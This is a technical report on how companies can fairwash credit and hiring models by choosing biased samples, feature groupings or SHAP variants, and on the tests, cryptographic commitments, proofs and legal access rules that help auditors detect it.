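An auditor can check whether a misleading value arose by chance by asking for another random sample. If chance made sex look unimportant in the first sample, the second will probably give a value closer to the truth. Several samples that all favour the company are also suspicious, because sampling error is about as likely to raise a value as to lower it. Ten independent samples would all favour the company by chance about once in a thousand times.

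To judge whether a company's way of grouping ages is misleading, comparing the explanation with the model in use is more useful than repeating the explanation on new draws of data, because a flattering grouping gives a similar result on every draw. If the model receives age ranges, an explanation that uses the same ranges describes it correctly, but if it receives exact ages, the company needs a good reason for giving SHAP anything else. A result that favours the company is not in itself suspicious, because grouping tends to lower a feature's importance whatever the analyst's motive.

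The hardest case is a defensible choice that fits the model but that the company made after seeing the results. Eight versions of Shapley values and six ways of grouping ages, from two ranges to seven, already give 48 possible explanations. A company that computes all of them and reports the one with the lowest value for age has searched for that result, even if another analyst might have picked the same version in good faith. The two reports would be identical, but an auditor can use records of the work to learn what each analyst tried before choosing. Rules that fix the choices in advance would make this difference irrelevant.

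Without such records or rules, the auditor can still compute several alternatives. If age matters little in all of them, the company's reason for choosing one is unimportant. If age matters little only in the version the company reported, the auditor has grounds to reject that version without proving intent.

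## Can an auditor detect a biased sample?

An auditor can test whether a sample looks like a random draw only by comparing it with a separate reference. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves, within its formal model of an audit, that nobody can detect fairwashing (false evidence that a model is fair) without an external reference. In the audit that Laberge and colleagues describe, the reference is a list of every person's score, which the company provides at the start. The list contains no features except the sensitive one, so the auditor can check only whether the scores in the sample look like a random draw from the list.

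### Two tests on two groups

Laberge and colleagues gave their auditor two standard tests in 2022. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the whole shape of two sets of scores. For each possible score, it finds the share of people at or below that score in each set, and its result is the largest difference between the two shares. The auditor draws its own random sample from the full list, as large as the company's, and compares the two. The Wald test compares averages:

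Wald = (average score in the company's sample − average of all the group's scores) / (σ / √M)

Here σ is the standard deviation of all the group's scores and M is the number of records in the sample. The divisor, σ/√M, is the standard error, the typical distance between the average of a random sample and the true average.

Running both tests on both groups makes four tests. If each wrongly flagged 5% of honest samples, and the four were independent, an honest company would face at least one false alarm about 19% of the time. The auditor therefore divides the 5% by four and flags a sample only if some test gives a result that fewer than 1.25% of honest samples would produce. For the Wald test, this raises the threshold from about 2 standard errors to about 2.5. (The paper's pseudocode applies the Wald test to the auditor's own sample, which could reveal nothing about the company's. The appendix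 applies it to the company's sample, so the pseudocode probably contains a slip.)

To check the false-alarm rate, the researchers drew 1,000 honest samples in each setting and ran the tests on them. The share flagged ranged from 3.8%, for random forests on the Communities data, to 5.0%, for boosted trees on the Marketing data. The detector is therefore calibrated, meaning that it flags honest companies no more often than intended. A calibrated detector can still miss most dishonest samples, and this one consistently failed to detect Fool SHAP with 200 records from each group.

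The tests fail partly because the company runs them itself beforehand and discards any weights that they flag in 10% or more of its trials. They are therefore only about twice as likely to flag a company that uses this attack as to flag an honest one. If one company in ten cheats, a flag raises the probability that a particular company is cheating from 10% to about 20%, and a pass lowers it only to about 9.5%.

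The same tests soon detected the genetic attack on the Marketing and Communities data, but detected it less often on the Adult Income data. They can detect the editing only through its effect on the model's scores, so an edited record can describe an impossible person and still pass if the model gives that person an ordinary score.

The auditor could also make better use of the list of scores by comparing the company's 200 scores with the entire list instead of with another 200 drawn at random. The random draw adds its own sampling error, and at the corrected threshold the largest difference between the shares has to reach about 16 percentage points before the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test flags it. Using the entire list would lower this to about 11 points without reducing anyone's privacy. It would also make the result repeatable, since at present running the test again with a new random draw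 can give a different answer.

### How large a shift can the tests reveal?

A test's power is the probability that it detects a real difference, which depends on the sample size. Suppose the men's scores have a standard deviation of 0.3. With 200 records, the standard error is 0.3/√200, or about 0.021, so the Wald test flags a sample whose average is off by more than about 0.053. With 2,000 records, the threshold falls to about 0.017.

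A company whose weights shift the average by exactly the threshold escapes detection half the time, because its sample's average is as likely to fall below the threshold as above it. For the auditor to catch four in five biased samples, the shift must be about 0.071 with 200 records or 0.022 with 2,000.

These figures are large compared with the gaps. When the gap is 0.10 to 0.12, as it is on the Florida and Marketing data, a sample of 200 could misstate the average by half the gap and still have an even chance of passing the Wald test.

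### Why more records may not help

Fool SHAP needs little of this slack. In the example with four kinds of male applicant, the credit union could halve the Shapley value of sex, from −0.10 to −0.05, by replacing homeowners who scored 0.5 with members who had the same score. Tests on the scores will flag the altered sample as often as an honest one, whether it has 200 records or 200,000.

The company can go further if it accepts some risk of detection. If it moves the average by one standard error, about 0.02 with 200 records, the Wald test flags only about 7% of samples. In the credit-union example, this brings the Shapley value of sex another 0.01 closer to zero. A larger sample would remove most of this extra 0.01, but not the 0.05 that the company gained by swapping men with equal scores.

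An auditor who looked at the features could easily detect the bias. In a sample of 200, the fall in the share of homeowners from 50% to 25% is about seven standard errors, far more than chance would plausibly produce. The evidence is even clearer among the men who score 0.5. An unbiased sample would contain about 100 of them, half of them homeowners, but the biased sample contains no homeowners with that score. Comparing features among people with similar scores is generally a good test, because Fool SHAP works mainly by exchanging such people.

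Both checks require counts for the whole group, such as the number of homeowners at each score level. The company could supply these counts without revealing anyone's complete record, but the auditor would have to trust that the counts are accurate.

With enough reference data, the auditor could test the features jointly. Once the model and the foreground are fixed, a background record's ψ (the sensitive feature's Shapley value against that record alone) depends only on the record's features. A background that matches the population's joint feature distribution therefore gives the right Shapley value.

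In practice, there are too many combinations of columns to check them all. After encoding, the Adult data has 40 columns, which form 780 pairs. Suppose the company moves the value of sex by 0.05 and the ψ values span a range of 0.5. By the limit on reweighting, the share of some group must then change by at least 10 percentage points. With 200 records, this change is about three standard errors, but an auditor who checks every pair must ignore changes below about four, or honest samples will often fail. With 2,000 records, the same change is about nine standard errors. More records therefore greatly help an auditor who tests features, provided that the group whose share changed shows up in some pair of columns. The group might instead depend on five columns at once, in which case checking pairs could miss it.

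Repeated rows are a simpler clue. If the company draws its 200 records with replacement from 10,000 people, as in the published procedure, an unbiased draw will contain about two pairs of identical entries, while a draw with weights concentrated on 500 people will contain about 40. The company can avoid this by limiting how often it uses each person, but doing so somewhat weakens the attack.

### An authority that holds the full data

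In a 2025 paper (revised 2026), Lafargue and colleagues studied a company facing a much stronger opponent. An auditor measures fairness on a sample that the company chose. A supervisory authority, such as a banking regulator or a court-appointed expert, can then demand the full dataset and test whether the sample was representative. The company is liable if its model is unfair, and also if its sample prevented the auditor from finding out.

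The company in this study fakes the disparate impact ratio rather than an explanation. This ratio is the lower group's rate of favourable decisions divided by the higher group's, and the company usually needs it to be at least 0.8. If a lender approves 70% of men and 50% of women, the ratio is 0.71 and the demographic parity gap is 20 percentage points. If it approves 30% of men and 10% of women, the gap is the same but the ratio is 0.33.

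The researchers trained neural networks on seven datasets. They then built misleading versions of the test data by reweighting records, swapping them for similar ones or editing them, each time trying to reach a target ratio with as little change as possible. They drew samples from these versions and ran the authority's tests on them. The full data had 5,000 people for Adult Income and 20,000 for each of the other datasets, so a 10% sample had 500 or 2,000 records.

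Six of the seven tests work in the same way. The authority measures the distance between the company's sample and the full data, then draws many random samples of the same size and measures their distances too. If the company's sample is further away than 95% of the random ones, it fails. The authority uses three distances:

- The Wasserstein distance works as in Fool SHAP, but between records instead of scores.
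- The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how improbable the sample's mix of records is, given the full data. It is infinite if the sample contains a record that the full data does not.
- The maximum mean discrepancy compares how similar records are within each dataset with how similar they are across the two.

The authority computes each distance twice, once using only the sensitive feature and the decision, and once using all the other features as well. The seventh test is a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the decisions. A sample that fails any of the seven tests counts as detected.

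The table shows the highest ratio that any method reached without detection:

| Dataset | True ratio | Highest undetected, 10% sample | Highest undetected, 20% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Income | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Travel Time | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Mobility | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Bank Account Fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
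| Public Coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | No improvement |

Doubling the sample lowered the highest undetected ratio on every dataset. The company could reach 0.8 without detection only on Income, Travel Time and Bank Account Fraud. Income and Travel Time started fairly close to 0.8. Bank Account Fraud started far below it, but only about 1% of its records have a positive outcome, so changing a few records was enough.

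Sampling error probably explains much of this pattern. The company can only change the ratio by changing the share of favourable decisions in at least one group. The authority tests those shares directly, so the company can't shift the ratio much further than chance might without being detected. A 10% sample of the Adult data has 500 people. If a third of them are women and the model makes favourable decisions for 9% of women and 30% of men, the ratio in random samples has a standard deviation of about 0.08, so 0.54 is about three standard deviations above the true ratio. For the 20% sample, 0.42 is about two standard deviations above it. When outcomes are rare, as in the fraud data, chance alone can change the ratio a lot.

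Edited records were much easier to detect than reweighted ones. On the Employment, Public Coverage and Bank Account Fraud data, the editing methods produced no improvement that went undetected, because the tests based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence rejected every sample. An authority with the full dataset could also look up each edited record and find that no such person exists.

The authority in this study is stricter than a real one could be. Each of its seven tests has a 5% false-alarm rate, with no correction for running all of them, so an honestly drawn sample could fail at least one test up to 35% of the time. The true figure is lower because the tests overlap. Even so, a regulator who wanted to wrongly flag no more than 5% of honestly drawn samples would need higher thresholds, and more manipulated samples would then pass than the table shows.

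The researchers also tried the matching method on photographs of celebrities, with tests that compared features extracted by image-recognition networks. The true ratio was about 0.35. With 10% samples, the company could claim a ratio of at least 0.95 in 14 of the 18 combinations of manipulation and test. With 20% samples, the ratio it could claim always stayed below 0.7.

### Drawing until a sample passes

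A company can run the tests itself before it submits a sample. If the first sample fails, it can keep drawing from the same weights until one passes, and the auditor will see only that one. Suppose the tests catch 90% of the samples from a certain set of weights. The company will need ten draws on average, and only 100 even if the tests catch 99%.

Lafargue and colleagues found the ratios in the table this way. They drew 100 samples for each target ratio, starting at 1 and lowering the target in steps of 0.05 until a sample passed. Where the search succeeded, the median number of draws before the first success was 4 and the average was about 11. Stopping after 10 draws would have given the same result in 95% of cases.

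A manipulator can also defeat a test that seems reliable by drawing more samples. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave up on a manipulation after 30 failed samples. When they allowed up to 1,000 draws against two of the tests, the verdict after 30 was right only 73% of the time. The 2019 method passed all seven tests only five times in 10,000, but at that rate it would need about 2,000 draws for one success. Based on the running times the paper reports for five of the tests, checking 2,000 samples of 500 records would take about an hour.

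Fool SHAP doesn't use this trick, since the company in its attack draws one final sample without checking it. A company that checked its sample and redrew it if necessary could use more aggressive weights, so it could probably achieve larger reductions than the published ones and still pass these two tests.

Redrawing works only if the company knows the tests. Lafargue and colleagues consider this a reasonable legal assumption, and a company could guess the standard tests even if they weren't disclosed. It would have more trouble with a check that depends on a choice the auditor makes later, such as which features to compare. But an auditor who keeps trying comparisons will eventually find a difference by chance, even in an honestly drawn sample, and so needs either a stricter threshold or a second sample to confirm any difference.

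The variety of tests also matters. Tests based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence often detected manipulations designed to keep the Wasserstein distance small. The most successful manipulation methods evaded both kinds of test reasonably well. Adding the two tests based on the maximum mean discrepancy made almost no difference, so an extra test helps only if it measures something the others miss.

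### From fairness metrics to Shapley values

The ceilings in the table do not apply to explanations, because Fool SHAP can leave the scores and decisions looking typical. The four tests that use only the sensitive feature and the decision would therefore miss a careful version of Fool SHAP at any sample size. The three tests that also use the other features might detect it, but nobody seems to have tried this.

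An auditor who tested the sample's features would have a good chance of detecting the published version of the attack, because its penalty ignores them. A company that expected such a test could add the features to its penalty, as the 2019 method did, and the faster calculation by Yamamoto and Hara would make this practical for large datasets. The attack would probably become weaker, because the company could then exchange only people with similar features, whose ψ values are usually similar too. How far auditors can rely on testing depends largely on how much weaker the attack would become, which is an open question.

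The findings about larger samples and repeated draws should also apply to explanations, as long as the tests cover the features. Here too, a company can search privately for a sample that passes, but larger samples make this harder.

An authority with the full data and access to the model hardly needs to test the company's sample. It can compute the disparate impact ratio on everybody, or compute Shapley values from a sample it draws itself. The tests would mainly show whether the company had tried to deceive the auditor, which matters for liability but not for determining whether the model uses sex.

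### What the auditor needs besides the sample

Closer access to the model does not solve the problem. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of the audited model the auditors could see, how many queries they could make and how large they were. In one task, the auditor had to decide whether a developer had reported the model's real answer to a query or its answer to a different input. Access to the model's inner layers was decisive, and the early layers helped most. Access mattered less than the number of queries and the auditor's size when the task was to estimate the demographic parity gap.

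When a sample is biased, the model's answers are genuine, but the auditor lacks information about the people outside the sample.

Even a representative sample does not rule out manipulation. In *Fairness Auditing*, Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026) consider an auditor who picks the records itself and a company that then deploys a different model, which matches the audited one only on those records. Suppose the data covers 1,000 men, of whom the original model approves 600, and 1,000 women, of whom it approves 400. The company can widen the gap in approval rates by approving the 400 rejected men and rejecting the 400 approved women. If the auditor checks 200 of these 800 people, the company can still change the decisions for the other 600, and the gap rises from 0.2 to 0.8. This worst case assumes that the new model can give any answer for any record. The logistic regressions and neural networks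 in the paper's experiments moved the gap less. Verma and colleagues treat biased sampling as a separate problem, and a test for one problem does not guard against the other.

Interactive proofs, studied in theoretical computer science, offer a more general way to think about checking a sample with help from someone untrustworthy. A prover who knows the whole distribution tries to convince a verifier that the distribution has some property, and the verifier should reject false claims. With this help, the verifier often needs much less data than it would alone. *Verification of Statistical Properties* (2026) shows that with a small change in what the proof must achieve, a fixed number of samples can be enough, however large the distribution.

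The main example in that paper is proving that two distributions are far apart. An audited party would instead want to prove that its sample is close to the population, so the result does not transfer directly. *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (2026) explains that the verifier in these proofs can also draw its own samples from the distribution. An auditor whose only complete records come from the audited party cannot independently sample the features. It can sample from the list of scores, but this only lets it verify claims about scores.

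## Which safeguards take the choice away from the audited party?

In the audit that Laberge and colleagues describe, the company picks the 200 men and 200 women whose data the auditor receives. The auditor could pick them instead. It would see no more personal data than before, so the company would have no privacy reason to refuse.

### Letting the auditor draw the sample

The auditor already has a list of everybody's sex and score. It could choose 200 men from the list at random and ask for their complete records, but this wouldn't prevent the swaps that the attack on SHAP relies on. If the auditor picks a homeowner who scored 0.5, the company can send the record of another male member who also scored 0.5 but doesn't own a home. The auditor would run the model on this record, get 0.5 and find nothing wrong.

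The company therefore has to fix the complete records before the auditor chooses. It can do so without showing them to anyone by publishing a cryptographic commitment, a short string computed from the data. The string reveals nothing about the records, and the company cannot later find different records that match it. In one common design, the company computes a 32-byte code from each record, combines the codes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single code is left to publish. To reveal one record out of 20,000, it sends that record and the 15 codes that link it to the published one. Those codes take up less than 500 bytes in total.

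The company may worry that the auditor will keep drawing until a sample looks bad. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) solves a similar problem for an explanation method that needs random numbers. The company commits to a secret random number, and the other side then sends one of its own. The sum determines the draw, so neither side can steer the result.

Committing to the dataset before drawing a random sample stops the published attack on SHAP. It also stops a company from redrawing until a sample passes, or editing records once it knows which ones the auditor wants. Both steps take negligible computation. But the commitment preserves the dataset as the company built it, including any records it invented and any gaps where it left people out.

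An auditor can catch invented people fairly easily by checking identities in a random sample. In the earlier example, a company had to move at least a tenth of the weight to shift the value of sex by 0.05. If a tenth of the committed men do not exist, a random sample of 200 of these men will include about 20 invented ones. Checking identities takes time, but the auditor only has to check the people in the sample.

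Missing people are harder to notice. Suppose the credit union with four equally common kinds of male applicant drops every man who has a home but no membership, and then commits to the remaining data. A perfectly random sample of that data gives a Shapley value of about −0.07 for sex instead of −0.10. The men's average score is still 0.5, and the list of scores comes from the same pruned data, so neither reveals the gap. To find it, the auditor needs information from outside the dataset. It could compare the number of men with an independent count, or find some male applicants itself and ask the company to open their records. If it found 20, about five would have no record, because a quarter of the men are missing.

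### Records the company never touched

If the auditor collects its own records, the company gains nothing by selecting, editing or omitting records. This is the most complete protection against manipulated data, and usually the most expensive. The auditor needs every feature the model takes as input, in the company's format. For a lender, that could mean credit files and account histories, which the auditor might need each person's permission to obtain.

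The people in the auditor's dataset may also differ from the company's customers. The limit on reweighting then applies to the auditor's own error. If a tenth of the weight is on the wrong kinds of people, the value for sex could again be off by 0.05, and a company could fairly object to a finding that depends on a difference of that size.

The objection matters less if the auditor asks only whether the model uses sex. If changing only the sex in a real person's record changes the score, the model uses sex for that person, whoever the company's other customers are. Outside records can therefore prove that it does, but they are weaker evidence of how much of the company's gap comes from the model's use of sex.

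### Fixing encodings and comparison groups in advance

A company with an honest sample can still choose age ranges, a comparison group or a version of SHAP after seeing how each affects the result. A regulator can prevent this by making these choices itself before anyone computes an explanation. It might require companies to explain all women against all men, to give SHAP the same features that the deployed model receives, and to report the first run.

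Such rules stop companies from using the all-female background, merging racial categories or searching through dozens of defensible versions. They require no extra computing, but they are inflexible. A comparison that suits a hiring model may poorly explain why a lender rejected an individual borrower, and a bad rule would distort every audit in the same way. The regulator could let companies propose an additional comparison if they propose it before computing it. Companies would also know the rule when they design their models, so a company that expects an audit of the Shapley value for sex could replace sex with a close substitute, which the rule would not catch.

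### Proving a calculation on private data

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. A company could commit to its model and all its records, publish a Shapley value, and prove that this model and these records produce it. Outsiders would not see the records, so privacy would no longer be a reason to use a sample.

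*ExpProof* shows how this works for LIME, a method that explains one prediction by fitting a simple linear model to the original model's scores for similar artificial records. In its scenario, a bank commits to its model once, then gives each customer a decision, an explanation and a proof. The proof covers the random choice of artificial records, the model's output on each and the fitted linear model. To save computation, the proof only shows that the bank's solution is close enough to the best fit, without repeating the fitting.

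Yadav and colleagues tested the system on three datasets, including Adult Income, using forests of five or six trees and neural networks with two layers of 16 neurons. For the neural networks, with 300 artificial records per explanation, the bank needed at most about a minute and a half to produce a proof of 13 kilobytes, and the customer could check it in 0.12 seconds. A variant that first searches for the nearest point with the opposite decision took nearly five minutes. The system has to round the networks' weights to four decimal places, which lowered accuracy by about 1%.

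No published system seems to do this for SHAP or PD. It might be feasible for PD. A PD calculation for sex on 200 records needs 400 model outputs, not many more than LIME's 300, although the proof would also have to link each record to the commitment. For SHAP, computing exact global Shapley values with ten features and 100 records from each group can take 10,000 × 1,024 outputs, or about 10 million. If proving time grew in proportion, a proof would take about four weeks, compared with 70 seconds for a typical LIME proof. Faster methods, such as those for decision trees, might shorten this.

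Later work has mostly applied proofs to other problems. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025) covers tracing a model's behaviour back to its training records, and mainly shows that the number of models the checker has to retrain does not depend on the size of the dataset. *ZK-Value* (2026) proves Shapley values on committed data, but these measure what each training record is worth, not how much a model relies on a feature. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) applies proofs to the outputs of DeepSeek-V3, a very large language model, but still requires heavy computation. A lender's model is far smaller, so the main obstacle for SHAP is the number of outputs to prove.

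Even a proof that was easy to compute would not show that the background data is representative. In the example with two men, a background with one homeowner for every nine members gave a value of −0.02 for sex. The company could commit to that background and prove, correctly, that it gives −0.02. A company can also prove statements about the data it committed to, for instance that half of the men in it own homes, but somebody has to know from another source that half is the right share.

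Yadav and colleagues point out that their proofs cannot stop a company from training a model that discriminates while producing harmless-looking explanations. They regard proof of correct computation as one of three requirements, since explanations must also be reliable and resist attack.

### Reporting a range

When the right background is uncertain, an auditor can report the lowest and highest values that plausible backgrounds would give. The limit on reweighting provides such a range. If the background could be wrong by a total variation distance of δ (delta), the value of sex lies within

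reported value ± δ × (largest ψ − smallest ψ)

and it also has to lie between the smallest and largest ψ. In the two-man example, ψ is −0.2 against the homeowner and 0 against the member. Equal weights give these ranges:

| Possible error in the background (δ) | SHAP value of sex | Gap between the two points of the PD curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | −0.11 to −0.09 | 0.18 to 0.22 |
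| 0.1 | −0.12 to −0.08 | 0.16 to 0.24 |
| 0.4 | −0.18 to −0.02 | 0.04 to 0.36 |
| 0.5 | −0.20 to 0 | 0 to 0.40 |

The published PD theorem from Baniecki and colleagues is too loose to help here. At δ = 0.4, it allows the PD for women to take any value the model can output, while the actual spread of the two men's scores limits the PD to between 0.14 and 0.46.

A dishonest company would report −0.02 instead of the honest value, −0.10. An auditor who allowed for an error of 0.4 around the reported figure would get a range from −0.10 to 0, which just includes the honest value. But if the company left out all homeowners, every ψ in the sample would be 0 and the range would shrink to a single point. Auditors should therefore work out the possible values of ψ by querying the model on their own records instead of relying on the sample.

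The auditor also has to justify δ. A survey might show that between 45% and 55% of male applicants own homes, which would suggest a δ of 0.05 in this example because the two men differ only in home ownership. With more features, matching one share proves little about the rest. But if the auditor judges the company by the unfavourable end of the range, the company has a reason to narrow the range by providing better evidence about its customers.

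Cifuentes, Bertossi and colleagues (2024), in *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP Score in Explainable Machine Learning*, gave the frequency of each feature an interval and looked for the highest and lowest SHAP values that frequencies within those intervals could produce. If all features are yes-or-no and independent, both extremes occur where each frequency is at either the top or the bottom of its interval. Eight features have 256 such combinations, but 30 have over a billion. The problem is NP-complete even for decision trees, so no known algorithm solves it quickly in every case.

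Their experiment used 20,640 Californian housing records with eight features. They explained 20 predictions of a decision tree, estimating the frequencies from five small samples at a time. When each sample held 6.4% of the data, the choice of frequencies could still change the three most important features for 4 of the 20 predictions. At 12.8%, the full ranking was still uncertain for 10 of them. These ranges don't cover manipulation in which a company changes which features occur together without changing how often each one occurs.

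Other ranges measure different kinds of uncertainty. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* recommends reporting the spread over several runs, which shows how much the values vary with the random draw. But if every run draws from the same biased pool, the results will cluster around the wrong value. In *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) calculate how far SHAP values could move if a few more training records with unknown outcomes were added to a tree's branches. They keep the background data fixed, so a narrow interval doesn't show that the company chose those records fairly.

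### Looking behind the average

A PD curve is an average of individual curves, one per record, and an auditor can plot them all. Suppose a sample of 200 men contains 20 homeowners and 180 members, the manipulated ratio of one to nine. The PD gap is only 0.04, but 20 of the individual curves fall by 0.4 when the model receives "woman" instead of "man", while the other 180 are flat. An auditor who saw these curves would know that sex strongly affects the model's output for some people, and could ask how common such people are outside the sample.

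If the sample contains no homeowners, all the lines are flat. The auditor can still change a member's record so that he owns a home, and when the auditor then changes his sex, his score drops from 0.9 to 0.5. Changing one feature at a time takes few queries, but effects that appear only when several features change together are harder to find. Some of the altered records may describe people who could not exist, and a company that has tampered with its model could hide the model's behaviour on those records.

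Observational SHAP offers some protection against a tampered model, but only with a good estimate of how the features are related. Sarpong and Commey note that exact conditional averages can't be computed except in special cases. Practical versions assume the data follow a convenient distribution or train a second model to generate realistic records, which someone must also check. The auditor could train this second model on a random sample to keep the company from influencing it, but 200 records is a small sample for modeling dozens of features.

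### What a reporting checklist adds

Sarpong and Commey also propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use explanations like SHAP. It asks authors to report how they grouped features, which reference records they used and how many, how they filled in missing features, and which random seeds they set. An auditor with this information could repeat the calculation and would notice many convenient choices, such as an all-female set of reference records. Most of the checklist takes little work to fill in, but two items require tests of the explanation.

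None of the checklist's ten items covers who chose the records or whether that person had already seen the results. In the checklist's own example, a credit-risk study reports that its background is the training data, represented by 1,000 records. A company could write the same sentence about 1,000 records it had picked to hide the effect of sex, and a reader could not tell the difference. Sarpong and Commey argue that dependence on the reference data is a fault only if researchers fail to state their choice or if they present the result as the only correct one. That is reasonable for a scientist who shares the data, but in an audit the checklist would also need to cover who drew the sample, from which dataset, and when the company fixed that dataset.

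### Defences against other attacks

Several existing defences look for tampering with the model rather than manipulation through the choice of data. CAD-Detect, from *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, looks for models that treat an explainer's artificial queries differently from real records. The auditor collects reference records and notes the model's decision on each. For any new query, CAD-Detect compares the model's decision with those it made on the most similar reference records. If the decisions disagree much more often for artificial queries than for real ones, someone has probably tampered with the model to hide how it treats real records.

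CAD-Detect finds nothing if the model has not been tampered with, however the company chose its sample. The method does require the auditor to collect records independently of the company, and the auditor could use those records as the background instead of the company's sample. SHLIME, the 2025 defence by Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, combines SHAP with LIME to make a tampered model's bias harder to hide. It was not designed for biased samples either. The SHAP half would still depend on the company's background, and a disagreement between the two halves would not prove manipulation, because SHAP and LIME often differ on unmanipulated data.

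Attacks on reported scores leave different evidence. *The Unseen Hand* (Khan and Khan, 2026) considers an attacker who controls the reporting of a model's scores but not the model. The attacker reassigns scores among people, so the set of scores stays the same. On 520 diabetes records, the most effective setting cut the demographic parity gap from 0.47 to almost zero, and the SHAP value of sex fell to about zero. On German credit data, where the gap was already small, five of the six settings made it larger. Khan and Khan report that Yuan and Dasgupta proved in 2024 that exact Shapley values cannot reveal an earlier attack of this kind, though practical SHAP estimates detected it to varying degrees.

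An auditor with direct access to the model can expose either attack by resubmitting people's records and comparing the model's scores with the reported ones. But a biased sample of genuine records always passes this check, because the model really did produce every score in it.

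## What is an explanation worth when the audited company supplies the data?

A Shapley value of −0.02 for sex is an average over one set of records. An auditor has to make assumptions about the model, the records and the method to conclude from it that the model does not rely on sex for anyone it scores.

### From a small value to a clean model

| Subject | Premise | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
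| Model | The auditor is querying the model that makes the real decisions | The explanation describes a different model |
| Model | SHAP gets the features in the form the deployed model gets them | Age ranges or merged racial categories hide an effect |
| Records | They describe real people, and nobody relevant is missing | The company invented records or left people out |
| Records | Whoever picked them ignored the values they would produce | The sample favours people for whom sex matters little |
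| Method | The sensitive feature differs between foreground and background | An all-female background gives women a value of zero under any model |
| Method | Positive and negative effects do not cancel out | Large effects average to almost nothing |
| Method | Sampling error is small compared with the value | The value is small by luck |

A company that supplies the data controls both premises about the records, and the auditor can hardly check them from the scores alone.

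These premises matter much less when the value is large. Because interventional SHAP always gives zero to a feature that the model ignores, a value of −0.10 proves that the model's output depends on sex somewhere, even if the sample is badly biased. That dependence might appear only for combinations of features that no real person has, but the auditor can check this by changing the sex in real records. A small value computed from the company's records doesn't prove that the model ignores sex.

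Even if every premise holds, a small Shapley value for sex doesn't show that nobody's score depends on it. Suppose that 2% of the credit union's male applicants own homes and the rest are members without homes. For a woman who is neither a member nor a homeowner, unmanipulated background data gives a value of about −0.004 for sex. Yet each male homeowner scores 0.4 more than he would as a woman. The auditor can say only that direct use of sex explains little of the average difference.

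### Reproducing the company's figures

Auditors could already find advice not to rely on reported attributions alone. Laberge and colleagues showed that recomputing the attributions from a dataset the company supplies is not a reliable check either, because the company can choose a biased sample that produces the same flattering values for anyone who runs the standard SHAP library on it.

In the example with two men, the credit union could publish its background of one homeowner for every nine members and invite a hundred outsiders to check it. They would all get −0.02 without learning how many of the credit union's applicants own homes.

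A successful rerun shows that the company did not make up the number, make a coding error or report results from another model. But an honest company and one that selected its records would both pass, so passing should not change the auditor's view of which one it is dealing with. To tell them apart, the auditor needs records that the company did not choose.

### What each level of access supports

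| What the auditor has | Claims it can support | What it still cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Reported explanations only | The company reported these values, and they add up to the gap it reported | Whether the values come from this model or from real records |
| Supplied records and model queries | The values are correct for these records; changing sex does or does not change these people's scores | Whether the records resemble the company's customers |
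| The same, plus the model's outputs for everybody | The size of the gap; whether the sample's scores look typical | How the gap divides among the features |
| All records and model queries | How the gap divides among the features, overall and within subgroups | Whether the dataset is complete, and whether the features behind the gap are acceptable |

Some auditors receive records with the decisions attached but cannot query the model. For this case, Lafargue and colleagues included a method that changes only the recorded sex or decision of some people. With 10% samples of the Adult Income data, the method raised the disparate impact ratio from 0.30 to 0.50 without failing any of the authority's tests. An auditor who could query the model would notice any recorded decision that the model did not reproduce.

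The third level is weaker than it looks, because the company also supplies the list of outputs. If the auditor has complete records for only 400 people, it can confirm only those 400 scores by running the model. The size of the gap therefore depends partly on scores that the auditor has to take on trust.

Access to all the records improves an audit most. Lafargue and colleagues advise auditors not to let the company freely choose which subset of records it supplies and, where possible, to keep the right to see the full dataset or request more samples.

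### Who supplies the data under existing rules?

Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a high-risk system holds the data and usually carries out the first assessment. A system is high-risk if its purpose is listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes hiring and credit scoring, or if it is part of certain regulated products covered by Annex I. According to the 2026 amendment published on EUR-Lex, biometric systems are currently the only ones in Annex III that can require an outside assessor, so a company that builds a credit model assesses it itself.

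Public authorities can see much more. *Article 74* of the Act gives the market surveillance authorities that enforce it "full access" to a high-risk system's documentation and to the training, validation and testing datasets used to develop the system. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 74*, they can also exercise their powers remotely. For regulated financial firms, the authority is normally the financial supervisor, under a paragraph reprinted in Pehlivan, Forg and Valcke's commentary, *The EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act* (2024). In France, a bank would deal with the ACPR, the banking and insurance supervisor.

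This comes close to the highest level of access, but the company put the datasets together, and they are the ones used for development, so they may not match the people the model scores today. Equality bodies get access less directly. Under the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 77*, they obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority. If the documentation is not enough to establish whether someone broke the law, they can ask that authority to organise technical testing of the system.

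Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. But the 2026 amendment postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. These include the rules that define a high-risk system, so authorities will probably have little use for the right of access before then. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private lender could therefore keep using a credit model from 2027 for years without giving anyone access under Article 74.

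New York City's Local Law 144 lets an employer use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The city's 2023 rules call for historical data, meaning records from employers' actual use of the tool. If there is too little for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data, but the published summary must explain why and describe where the data came from. An employer may rely on an audit of other employers' historical data only if it contributed its own or has never used the tool. Even an independent auditor therefore gets historical data from employers and vendors with an interest in the result.

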